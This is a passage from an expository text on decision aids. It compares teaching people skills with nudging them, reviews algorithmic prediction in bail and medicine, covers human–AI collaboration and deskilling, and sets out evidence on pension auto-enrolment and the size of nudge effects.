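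It is also unclear whether anyone became a better decision-maker. Becker and colleagues suggest that people may have understood why the long-term rates matter, or may only have followed the on-screen advice. They did not test how people decided once the advice was removed.

### Boosts as public policy

The answer affects whether such an aid counts as a boost. In 2017 Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff set out boosting as a programme for governments, alongside nudging. A boost aims to build a skill, so its effect should last after the intervention ends. If people go back to their old behaviour, the intervention probably worked by changing their surroundings rather than their abilities. Nobody yet knows whether the mortgage advice is a boost or a way of letting a computer decide how to choose.

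Boosts also need people's cooperation. People have to pay attention to learn how to read a medical test, but an employer can enrol staff in a pension scheme without their attention. Supporters of boosts see this as an advantage, since people know what the lesson is for and can ignore it. In a 2025 review, Stefan Herzog and Hertwig argue that governments need capable and engaged citizens to deal with problems such as pandemics and manipulative digital technology, and that people's decisions are less flawed than supporters of nudging assume.

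Experiments can show whether people learn the skills, keep them and use them, but they can't settle what governments owe their citizens, which is part of this argument.

### Transfer, fading and uptake

People often fail to use what they know outside the setting in which they learned it. Morewedge and colleagues cite several cases. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well, but are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic are as likely as other academics to judge equivalent moral dilemmas differently. Physicians, like patients, choose differently when a treatment's outcomes are described as survival rates instead of death rates.

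Supporters of training can point out that most of these people had never been taught the skill they lacked. A weather forecaster learns from thousands of days of rain or sunshine, but that experience doesn't teach them how sure to be when naming a capital city. When Fong and colleagues taught a rule in general terms, people applied it to subjects the lesson hadn't covered.

But Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how well rules transfer. The lesson was still fresh when people were tested, and the subject areas were so broad that examples from one may not have tied the rule to any particular subject. They suspect that detailed lessons about a narrow subject, such as sport, would help more with that subject than with others. A hospital that wants better diagnoses may therefore do better to teach with medical cases than to rely on a general course.

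The benefits of lessons also fade. The players of the bias game lost about a quarter of their improvement within two or three months. Among the business students, 57% of those who had played within the previous 11 days chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played six or seven weeks earlier. Sellier and colleagues report that this difference could be due to chance, but the later group had only 57 students, too few to rule out a real decline. Neither study followed anyone for longer than three months, and people make some of their most important decisions decades after they leave school. A short lesson just before a decision would avoid much of the problem, and it would cost little to give because most of the expense is in producing it.

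Both difficulties are less serious if people have the advice in front of them, but people often don't follow it. In the road-trip experiment, only about half of the clicks matched the strategy, even though the advice stayed on the screen in red and people earned more by using it. Across both tasks, people looked nothing up in about a fifth of the trials in which they departed from the advice. In another third, they began with the nearest hotel or the first year's interest rate.

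## Handing decisions to computers

On the road trip, people ignored about half of the advice on their screens. That wouldn't have mattered if the computer had planned the trip itself. Fully outsourcing a decision means the computer's answer takes effect without anyone reviewing it, as when a bank's software blocks a suspicious payment. In many cases, though, the computer only gives advice, and a person who may know better makes the final decision. The same software can work well in one of these arrangements and badly in the other.

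### Why a formula can beat an expert

Suppose a university admissions officer wants to predict which applicants will get the best marks in their first year. Each applicant has a score out of 10 for school grades, an entrance test and an interview. The records of past students suggest this formula:

predicted mark = 5 × grades + 3 × test + 2 × interview

| Applicant | Grades | Test | Interview | Predicted mark |
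|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 9 | 66 |

The formula gives Ana the higher score every time. The officer has the same facts and may well agree that grades matter most. But Ben gave a memorable interview an hour ago, and without noticing, the officer multiplies the interview score by four and the grades by only three, so Ben gets 72 and Ana gets 61.

An officer who weighs everything correctly on average can still do worse than the formula. Suppose the formula's predictions typically miss by 10 marks, so their mean squared error is 100. The officer's predictions match the formula's on average but stray from it at random by about 6 marks from day to day. This adds 6² = 36 to the mean squared error, raising the typical miss to √136, or about 11.7 marks. These errors cancel out over a thousand applicants, but they still affect individual applicants because each is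 judged only once.

A computer also retains every cue, while an officer with a thick file may have forgotten the second page by the ninth. And the computer works the same way at the end of the day as at the start. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which researchers had fitted a formula to an expert's past judgments and then used it on new cases. The formulas usually predicted better than the experts they were based on. They contained no information that the experts lacked, so the gain probably came from applying the experts' own weights the same way every time.

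The American psychologist Paul Meehl drew his profession's attention to the question in 1954 with a short book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of the few studies he could find. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl says that studies since then have "tended overwhelmingly" to come out the same way. Meehl cites a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 studies of many kinds of prediction. No more than 5% favoured the clinicians, and roughly half found no clear difference. A formula therefore usually matches or beats the expert, and it is much cheaper to use.

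Meehl also saw how an expert could do better than a formula. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, because he goes every week. But someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People who can overrule a formula have difficulty recognising real exceptions like this one without also seeing exceptions where there are none.

### Bail in New York City

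In the United States, a judge decides whether someone who has been arrested can go home to await trial. The decision depends largely on predicting what the person would do if released. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, so they are a good test of whether a computer could do better. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues published a study of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* is a policy digest of an earlier draft for a broad audience.

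The researchers gave a machine-learning program each defendant's age, criminal record and current charge, but not their race or sex. They trained it on some of the cases to predict how likely a defendant was to miss their court date, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. They then used it to rank defendants from other cases by that risk. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% whom the program ranked as riskiest. Of those released, 56% failed to appear in court and 63% were rearrested before trial.

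It is much harder to work out how many failures the program would have prevented, because nobody knows whether the people judges kept in jail would have come to court. If judges jailed them for good reasons that don't appear in the file, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom, a program that released them would do worse than we would expect from the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while defendants get whichever judge is on duty. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 14 miss court. The program can then pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 8 of those 10 missed court, only 10 of the other 80 did, compared with the strict judge's 14. These outcomes are known because the lenient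 judge released all 90 and the court recorded what each of them did. In the real data too, the program chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did.

To estimate the effect of using the program for everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files. On that assumption, the program could have cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without any more failures. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail.

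These figures come from simulated release decisions, and they also depend on what the judges were trying to do. A judge who jails a man with a record of violence, though he is likely to come to court, may be protecting the man's neighbours rather than predicting badly. The program's choices also reduced violent crime in the simulation, but a judge may have other aims that nobody measured, such as letting a single parent keep their job.

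Not every program used in court does this well. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool, on more than a million defendants. It uses more than 130 variables, which its owner does not disclose. Yet *Psychological AI* reports that the tool's predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Why the computer's lead doesn't explain the human error

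A computer beating a person does not show that the person ran into a cognitive limit or used a bad rule. Computers beat people at multiplying ten-digit numbers because of people's cognitive limits, but the computer's strategy beat untrained players of the spider's web because many of them had not yet learned where to look first.

Some of the New York judges may have had too little time to take in the whole file, and some may have put too much weight on the current charge. They also seldom found out what became of the people they released, while the program learned from the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of cases. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, describes two kinds of error in American courts. Judges make predictable mistakes, such as releasing high-risk people and jailing low-risk ones. They are also inconsistent, since different judges treat similar defendants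 differently and the same judge may change from one day to the next. A formula removes the inconsistency, whatever its cause.

A computer's success can also be turned into something a person can use. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting whether defendants will come to court. It selects a few of the most useful facts, weights them by regression, and rounds the weights. Rounding loses some precision, but it can improve predictions for the same reason that simple rules can beat regression on new data. A judge could add up such a score on paper. If that worked as well as the full program, the judges' earlier errors would seem to come much more from lacking a rule than from a cognitive limit, even though a computer had found the rule.

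### Whether people improve on the computer's advice

Most people would probably rather have a judge or doctor who listens to a computer than a computer on its own. The hope is that the computer will catch the person's mistakes and the person will catch the computer's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this hope on 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers covered 420 newer papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They give the results as differences in performance, in standard deviations:

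| People using AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The second line of the table is less certain for newer AI systems, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But two almost entirely different sets of studies showed the same pattern.

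An experiment from the 2024 analysis, in which people had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, helps show what goes wrong. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding 69%.

With only two possible answers, the person's judgment matters only when they disagree with the AI. Suppose their mistakes are unrelated. Then both are right in 0.73 × 0.55 ≈ 40% of cases, only the AI is right in 0.73 × 0.45 ≈ 33%, and only the person is right in 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 15%. If the person sides with the AI in a share f of the disagreements, without any sense of which ones, then

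accuracy ≈ 0.40 + 0.33f + 0.15(1 − f) = 0.55 + 0.18f

Always siding with the AI gives 73% accuracy. People achieved 69%, as we would expect if they sided with it in about 78% of the disagreements and otherwise trusted themselves. To beat the AI, they would have had to be right more than half the time when they overruled it, which is hard for people who are right in less than a third of the disagreements.

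When people looked at pictures of birds, an AI with the same 73% accuracy had the opposite effect. People were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found this contrast across their data. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* supports this with evidence that people who made accurate forecasts could also tell when a model would help. But if AI systems overtake people at more and more tasks, cases like the hotel reviews will become more common than cases like the birds.

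More recent experiments suggest better ways to combine the two. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a language model adjusted a standard formula's recommendation for how much stock to order, and a person then made the final decision. This arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately with the same formula. The experiment covered only three ordering problems, so the result may not hold for others.

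The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI systems for about 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI systems tended to make different mistakes. The researchers pooled separate diagnoses, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. This is closer to letting a rule make the final decision than to giving a doctor advice.

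Another option is to give people and computers different parts of the job. In almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the computer both worked on the whole decision, and the person then chose. Only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without it. They treat this as an idea to test, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

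### Rejecting advice and trusting it too much

People can trust a computer's advice too little as well as too much. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's. Psychologists call this reluctance to use the model algorithm aversion. American judges, too, often overrule the risk scores they receive.

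But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people moved their estimates further toward advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. These findings may be compatible, because Logg's participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Someone who expects a computer to be perfect may follow it without question until they see it make a mistake and then ignore its advice, though one mistake is weak evidence about whether its judgments are better than theirs.

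In the 2024 analysis, neither telling people how sure the computer was nor telling them why it gave its answer made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, but this doesn't establish that they got better at spotting its errors. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

How much a person should trust a computer depends on how its record compares with their own. Someone who knows that a program is right 73% of the time and that they are right 55% of the time should follow the program unless they have a reason as good as a broken leg to overrule it. Few people know either figure, and someone who makes a type of decision only a few times in their life can hardly find out.

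### Losing the skill

People who let computers make a kind of decision for them may also become worse at making it themselves. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths. The software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients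 after.

A drop of six percentage points in three months would be alarming, but other things changed as well. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer growths. A larger share were men, who have more. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not adjust for how busy the doctors were. The analysis includes 1,382 examinations from the second period and only 795 from the first, counting those done with the software, so the doctors may have been rushing. The doctors found about as many advanced growths, the most dangerous kind, in both periods, although these were too rare for a firm comparison.

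*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills in this way. But that June Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had reported a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after the use of similar software. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

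| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got reliably better or worse at working without the software. Two of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last period, so their results are weak evidence. For the experienced doctors, the trial is precise enough to make it unlikely that the odds of finding a growth fell as much as they did in Poland. However, the software had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have depended on it.

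The experiments with language models are quicker and better controlled, but they concern learners more than experts. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had Americans solve 11 problems with fractions, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. These are the results for the 585 people in the second of their experiments:

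| Group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 77% | 7% |
| Chatbot, all users | 71% | 10% |
| Chatbot, mostly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Chatbot, mostly for hints | 76% | 5% |
| Chatbot available but not used | 89% | 7% |

The chatbot was assigned at random, so it probably caused the drop from 77% to 71%. The overall difference in skipping could be due to chance. People chose how to use the chatbot, which makes the lower rows harder to interpret. Those who ignored it did better than people without one, most likely because they were already good at fractions. The people who asked for answers may therefore have been weaker or less interested, although all the groups did about equally well on three easy problems beforehand. The test came minutes after the practice and correct answers earned no extra money, so people may have lost patience more than skill.

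*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. Their results with the AI had also overstated their unaided ability, which matters when judging whether a person could take over if the computer failed.

Relying on a chatbot doesn't always have this effect. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared learners with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how well they later did alone. Learners who got feedback prompting them to think about how they were using the help asked for fewer complete answers and did better afterwards, while a reward made no difference. The most likely danger is that people skip the practice they would have learned from, which is a good reason to build tutors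 differently from software that simply gives the answer.

Losing a skill matters little if a computer is always available and always better at the task, as with long division. It matters a great deal when a person has to check the computer's advice, as most hospitals and courts prefer. The check is useful when the person is good at the task. If relying on the advice makes them worse at it, they will also be worse at noticing when the advice is wrong.

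### When outsourcing is reasonable

Before a computer can take over a decision, somebody has to specify its goal. New York law did this for bail by telling judges to consider whether defendants would come to court. A program that ranks defendants very accurately by their risk of missing court can still be the wrong tool for a state concerned mostly with violence.

A program also needs data on similar cases, including how they turned out. The bail program had data on hundreds of thousands of past defendants, but the data showed whether defendants would come to court only for those who had been released. A program that learns from a hospital's past decisions may learn to repeat them, including the mistakes.

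Somebody must then be able to check the results, preferably by comparing them with what people would have achieved without the computer. That is difficult when a company keeps its method secret, as with COMPAS, though outsiders can still compare the program's predictions with what happened. Somebody must also be answerable for mistakes. A defendant kept in jail on a program's recommendation needs a person who can hear an appeal and change the decision. A judge who approves whatever the program recommends provides little check on it.

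These conditions are easiest to meet for decisions that an institution makes many times for a fixed purpose, like approving loans or screening X-rays. They are much harder to meet when people are pursuing their own aims. Suppose a woman is choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a worse one near her ageing father. A computer can predict her salary, her rent and perhaps her chances of promotion better than she can. But while the weights of 5, 3 and 2 in the admissions formula came from the marks of past students, no records can show how much a year near her father should count against a larger salary, because that depends on what she cares about.

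She can't easily check the result either, because she will live only one of the two lives, and whichever she chooses may change what she wants. She can usefully learn from data on other people who moved abroad how many regretted it, but their fathers were different from hers. Nobody else can really be answerable for the choice, since she bears most of the consequences.

The planning games avoid this difficulty because the experimenter gives everyone the goal of earning as much play money as possible. Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems builds both tutors and what it calls cognitive prostheses, which support people's decisions. Both depend on models that specify people's goals. For choosing a mortgage, "pay as little as possible" may be close enough. For choosing a job, the woman would have to supply the goal herself. A language model could help by asking her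 questions and suggesting weights, but only she could say whether they were right.

She can still hand over part of the decision. The computer could forecast the money and the career prospects, and she could decide what they are worth to her. Each would then do the part they are better at, and she would keep practising the part that nobody can do for her.

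## Nudging people toward better choices

A woman who starts a new job has to decide how much of her salary to put into a pension. Her employer could teach her about pensions, let software decide for her, or enrol her at 3% of her salary and leave her free to change the rate or to opt out by filling in a form. Thaler and Sunstein call this last approach a nudge. They hold that perfectly rational people would ignore a nudge, but ordinary people respond to it (Congiu and Moscati, 2022, *A Review of Nudges*).

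By that test, a nudge works only because people aren't perfectly rational. But nudges don't all rely on the same shortcoming, and some would influence a perfectly rational person too.

### How nudges work

The default is whatever happens if someone does nothing. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* cites a study by Eric Johnson and Goldstein in which about 10% of people were organ donors in countries where they had to sign up, compared with about 90% in countries where they had to opt out. These figures count people who had agreed to donate or whom the law presumed to have agreed, not actual transplants.

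*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* gives three reasons why people stick with a default. It saves them the effort of deciding. They may take it as advice from whoever set it. Or they may feel that switching would mean losing something they already have. The first reason fits the view that people try to save mental effort, and the second suggests that they lack knowledge and borrow someone else's. If the third is right, people have a bias, and whoever set the default is using it to push them toward a better choice.

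The psychologist Martina Raue describes automatic enrolment as a response to inertia and present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present. Someone who has meant to join the pension scheme "next month" for three years may have a good memory and know that they should join. With automatic enrolment, the same inertia keeps them in the scheme.

Other nudges make thinking easier. A phone company could print the total yearly cost on the first page of each contract, so that customers don't have to work it out from the monthly charges and fees. The assumption is that people would choose well if the important facts were easier to find. Labels and reminders are meant for people who lack a fact or have forgotten it, and a hospital report that gives counts instead of percentages is meant for readers the old format didn't suit. Raue notes that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff see such educative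 nudges as similar to short-term boosts.

A nudge may also change people's choices by giving them information. Sher et al. (2022) argue that seemingly incidental features of a choice can be informative. If an employer sets the default pension contribution at 6%, a new employee who knows nothing about pensions can reasonably infer that 6% is a sensible rate. Following the default would then be good reasoning rather than a bias.

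*Nudgeability* reports that in most studies nudges worked about equally well whether or not people were hurried or distracted. If nudges worked on fast, automatic thinking, as their supporters have often assumed, they should have worked best on people in that state. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether people already wanted the option matters more than whether they were hurried or distracted. Nudges may therefore be better at helping people do what they already mean to do than at correcting their reasoning.

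### Making the right thought cheaper

Designers usually choose nudges by intuition and then find out whether they work. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, proposed to calculate the best one in advance. They started from the model behind the planning games, in which every mental operation has a cost. In this model a nudge is a reduction r in the cost of some operation c:

new cost of c = old cost of c − r(c)

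No cost can fall below zero, and the reductions together can't exceed a fixed budget. Without a budget, the best nudge would simply make all thinking free. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the decision as a series of choices about what to think about next.
2. List the cost reductions that the budget allows.
3. State what the nudge should achieve.
4. Have a computer search for the reductions that achieve it best.

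Suppose someone is choosing a pension fund. Comparing the funds' fees would improve their choice by £40 on average, but it takes £45 worth of time and trouble. Comparing past returns would improve it by £3 and takes £10 worth. A sensible person does neither. If the designer can remove £15 worth of trouble in total, it is best to remove all of it from the fee comparison, which then takes £30 worth of trouble and leaves the person £10 better off. Removing all the trouble of comparing past returns would leave them only £3 better off.

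Callaway and colleagues suggest three goals for the third step. A nudge can make people more likely to choose a particular option, improve the quality of their choices, or improve quality while also taking into account the effort people spend deciding. A shop could use the first goal as easily as a health ministry could, because the computer will make it easy to see whatever makes the desired option look good. Callaway and colleagues used the third goal in their experiment.

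Researchers recruited 150 Americans online to choose between six bets. Each bet's payout depended on the colour of a ball drawn from a machine, and players could see how many balls of each colour it held. Many of the payouts were hidden. Revealing one took up to four clicks, and players lost a point for each click. Revealing everything would have taken 36 points on average. The nudge reduced the points needed to reveal some payouts, by only six in total. On some problems the computer chose which payouts to make easier to reveal, and on others it picked three at random and took two points off each.

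| Average points per problem | Random reductions | Computer's reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the chosen bet | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

People chose better bets and did less work to find them. But the computer knew all the hidden payouts when it decided which ones to make easier to check, so it could have told people which bet was best. An employer who designs a pension form knows much less about each employee's situation. The experiment also hid the nudges among random differences in how easy payouts were to check, whereas people in real life may guess what a designer wants them to do. Callaway and colleagues admit that their method ignores such guesses. It also assumes that people spend their effort nearly as well as they can, though a designer could replace that assumption with a more realistic one.

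A later paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), shows that models of this kind can reproduce the known effects of defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. It also compared nudges chosen by a model with nudges chosen in simpler ways. In that experiment, as described in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), people chose between five baskets of prizes and saw six pieces of information at the start. Three were always random, and the other three were either random, the most extreme values, or those the model predicted would help most. The model's nudges improved people's decisions more than the intuitive ones did.

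### Automatic enrolment

Automatic pension enrolment is the best-known success of nudging. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that when an American company enrolled new employees automatically, participation in its retirement plan rose from 49% to 86%. Governments had usually encouraged saving through tax breaks, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites Danish research in which each extra dollar of tax subsidy produced only one cent of new saving, while automatic contributions did far better.

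However, higher participation doesn't necessarily mean more saving. Suppose half of a firm's employees join the plan on their own and contribute 6% of their pay, so the average across all employees is 3%. If the firm then enrols everyone at 3% and nobody changes the rate, participation doubles but total saving stays the same. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that automatic enrolment might lower total savings after only a few years, because most people stayed at the default rate.

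*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people end up saving at nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, for new employees only. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

| Policy | Firms | Extra saving, as a share of income |
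|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment | 4 | 0.6% |
| Automatic increases, added to existing automatic enrolment | 2 | 0.2% |
| Both at once | 3 | 0.8% |

The average across the nine firms was 0.6%. The methods of the early studies, which assumed that people would carry on much as they did in their first year, would have given 2.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

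Much of the gap closed because employees who had not been enrolled automatically joined later or raised their contributions. In a larger group of about 20 firms, only 43% of people accepted the first automatic increase and 29% the third. Employees also changed jobs often. Some left too soon to keep the money their employer had added, and people who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

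Part of the problem is that American employers can close the smallest pension accounts and pay out the money. Choi and colleagues suggest making old savings harder to withdraw, or having people's contribution rates follow them to their next job. The nine firms they studied may also not be typical. When they assumed that people accept automatic increases as often as in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, the estimate for the firms that introduced both policies rose from 0.8% to 1.1%, still far below the early estimates.

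*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found much the same pattern in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. Automatic enrolment raised saving considerably after 12 months but only modestly after 36. Earlier researchers had estimated that people behaved as if opting out cost them thousands of dollars, which is hard to explain by the trouble of filling in a form. Choukhmane estimates the cost at about $250. His estimate is lower because people who don't save now can make up for it later, so they lose less by doing nothing. On this account, sticking with the default looks more like a reasonable way to avoid a chore than a serious bias.

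It is unclear where the extra money people save under automatic enrollment comes from. The Center for Retirement Research's *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* reports that in Britain new unsecured debt, such as credit card debt, offset about 20% of the gain in pension saving, while a study of American federal employees found little or no harm to their credit. In Oregon, which requires many firms to offer automatic retirement accounts, *How Do State “Auto-IRA” Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?* reports more retirement savings and larger bank balances, but also more credit card debt.

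Defaults also have less influence when people dislike them. In one plan with an unusually high default contribution rate, only 25% of employees were still at that rate a year after they were hired (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*). When Germany began automatically enrolling low-paid employees in the public pension, participation rose by 23 percentage points, although most people opted out (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter 2026, *Opt-in or opt-out?*). The default had a stronger effect on people who had more to gain from the pension and on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

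### How large the effects are

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measurements of how nudges affect many kinds of behaviour and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the typical person with the nudge would do better than about 67% of people without it, compared with 50% if the nudge did nothing.

That average came from published studies, and journals are more likely to publish striking results. Suppose 100 teams test a useless nudge on a few dozen people each. In some of the tests, the nudged group will do noticeably better by luck. If only those tests appear in journals, the nudge will look effective to anyone who averages them. Mertens and colleagues found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is one sign of this publication bias.

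Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data. They estimated how much likelier some results were to get published than others, and how far the reported effects shrank as studies became more precise. They did this once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study:

| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
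|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Maier and colleagues conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work. This is reasonable for nudges that provide information or assistance, where their analysis favours no average effect. But the analysis is inconclusive for nudges that change how choices are structured and for nudges as a whole, and the most precise results weakly favour a real effect. Evidence that labels and reminders do little on average is no reason to doubt that defaults change pension enrolment.

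*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and got an average effect of −0.01. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to replacing one average with another, because nobody thinks all nudges have the same effect. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied in almost every area, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero.

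Government trials avoid much of the problem of publication bias, because researchers can get the results whether or not they were good enough to publish. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared academic studies with trials by two "nudge units", which run such experiments for public bodies. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that the academic nudges raised the share of people who did what the designer wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the nudge units' by 1.4. Publication bias may explain most of the difference. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on Data Colada, also criticises the 8.7 figure, because it averages results that have too little in common.

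An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile. If a tax office is already writing to a million people, a better letter with that effect would persuade 14,000 more of them to pay on time, at almost no extra cost. But an effect of that size won't solve a serious social problem.

More recent work hasn't supported the old estimates. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with over 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was small, and after correction for publication bias it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found the same for health messages that tell people what others do. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found that the effects of nudges toward greener behaviour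 held for about 60 days, then weakened and varied more.

Some recent estimates of the average effect of nudges are large but hard to use. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* combined 37 studies of nudges, such as prompts, that encourage clinicians to talk to patients about what they want from treatment. On average, the odds of such a conversation rose about fourfold. But a hospital that tried a new nudge of this kind could expect anything from a fall of almost two thirds in the odds to a 47-fold rise. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

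Researchers have therefore started to ask when nudges work instead of whether they do. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) looks for patterns in 123 randomised trials, focusing on how motivated people already were and whether they only swapped one behaviour for another. For example, a gym reminder might have no effect on someone who already goes every day, or might get someone else to exercise there instead of running in the park.

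### The dispute over paternalism

Even a nudge that works may be objectionable. Critics consider nudging paternalistic because it steers people for their own good, and they ask what gives officials the right to do that. Thaler and Sunstein reply that a nudge leaves every option open, and that designers can't avoid influencing people. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and there has to be some rule for people who don't return a form.

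The second reply is stronger for cafeterias than for forms. For example, an employer can give everyone a form with no contribution rate filled in and require them to choose one before starting work. This takes everyone's time, but it doesn't favour any rate. The reply also doesn't show that designers should choose the arrangement they think best for people, since they could choose the one that is easiest to understand.

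Opting out also takes some effort. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises the complaint that people get their full choice back only if they give the form enough attention to consider it. That takes little effort for someone who reads the form. But the German default worked best on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled, and people who don't know a choice exists can't make it in practice.

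Gigerenzer argues that nudging treats people as unable to learn. He is partly right, since short lessons do improve people's judgment. According to Raue, Gigerenzer also blames Kahneman and Tversky for linking heuristics so closely to errors that people came to think of humans as irrational. Kahneman has replied that he and Tversky meant to show only that people are not the perfectly rational agents of economic theory.

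Supporters of nudging can also answer that they don't need to assume people can't learn. A person who could understand pensions after a two-hour lesson may still prefer to spend the evening with their children, and would need other lessons for insurance, mortgages and energy bills. Raue reports Sunstein's view that presenting a choice better might help when people make mistakes, and might itself be a boost. This reply is good for decisions that people make once and don't care to study, but weaker for recurring tasks like reading health statistics, where one lesson would help them many times.

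### Knowing what people want

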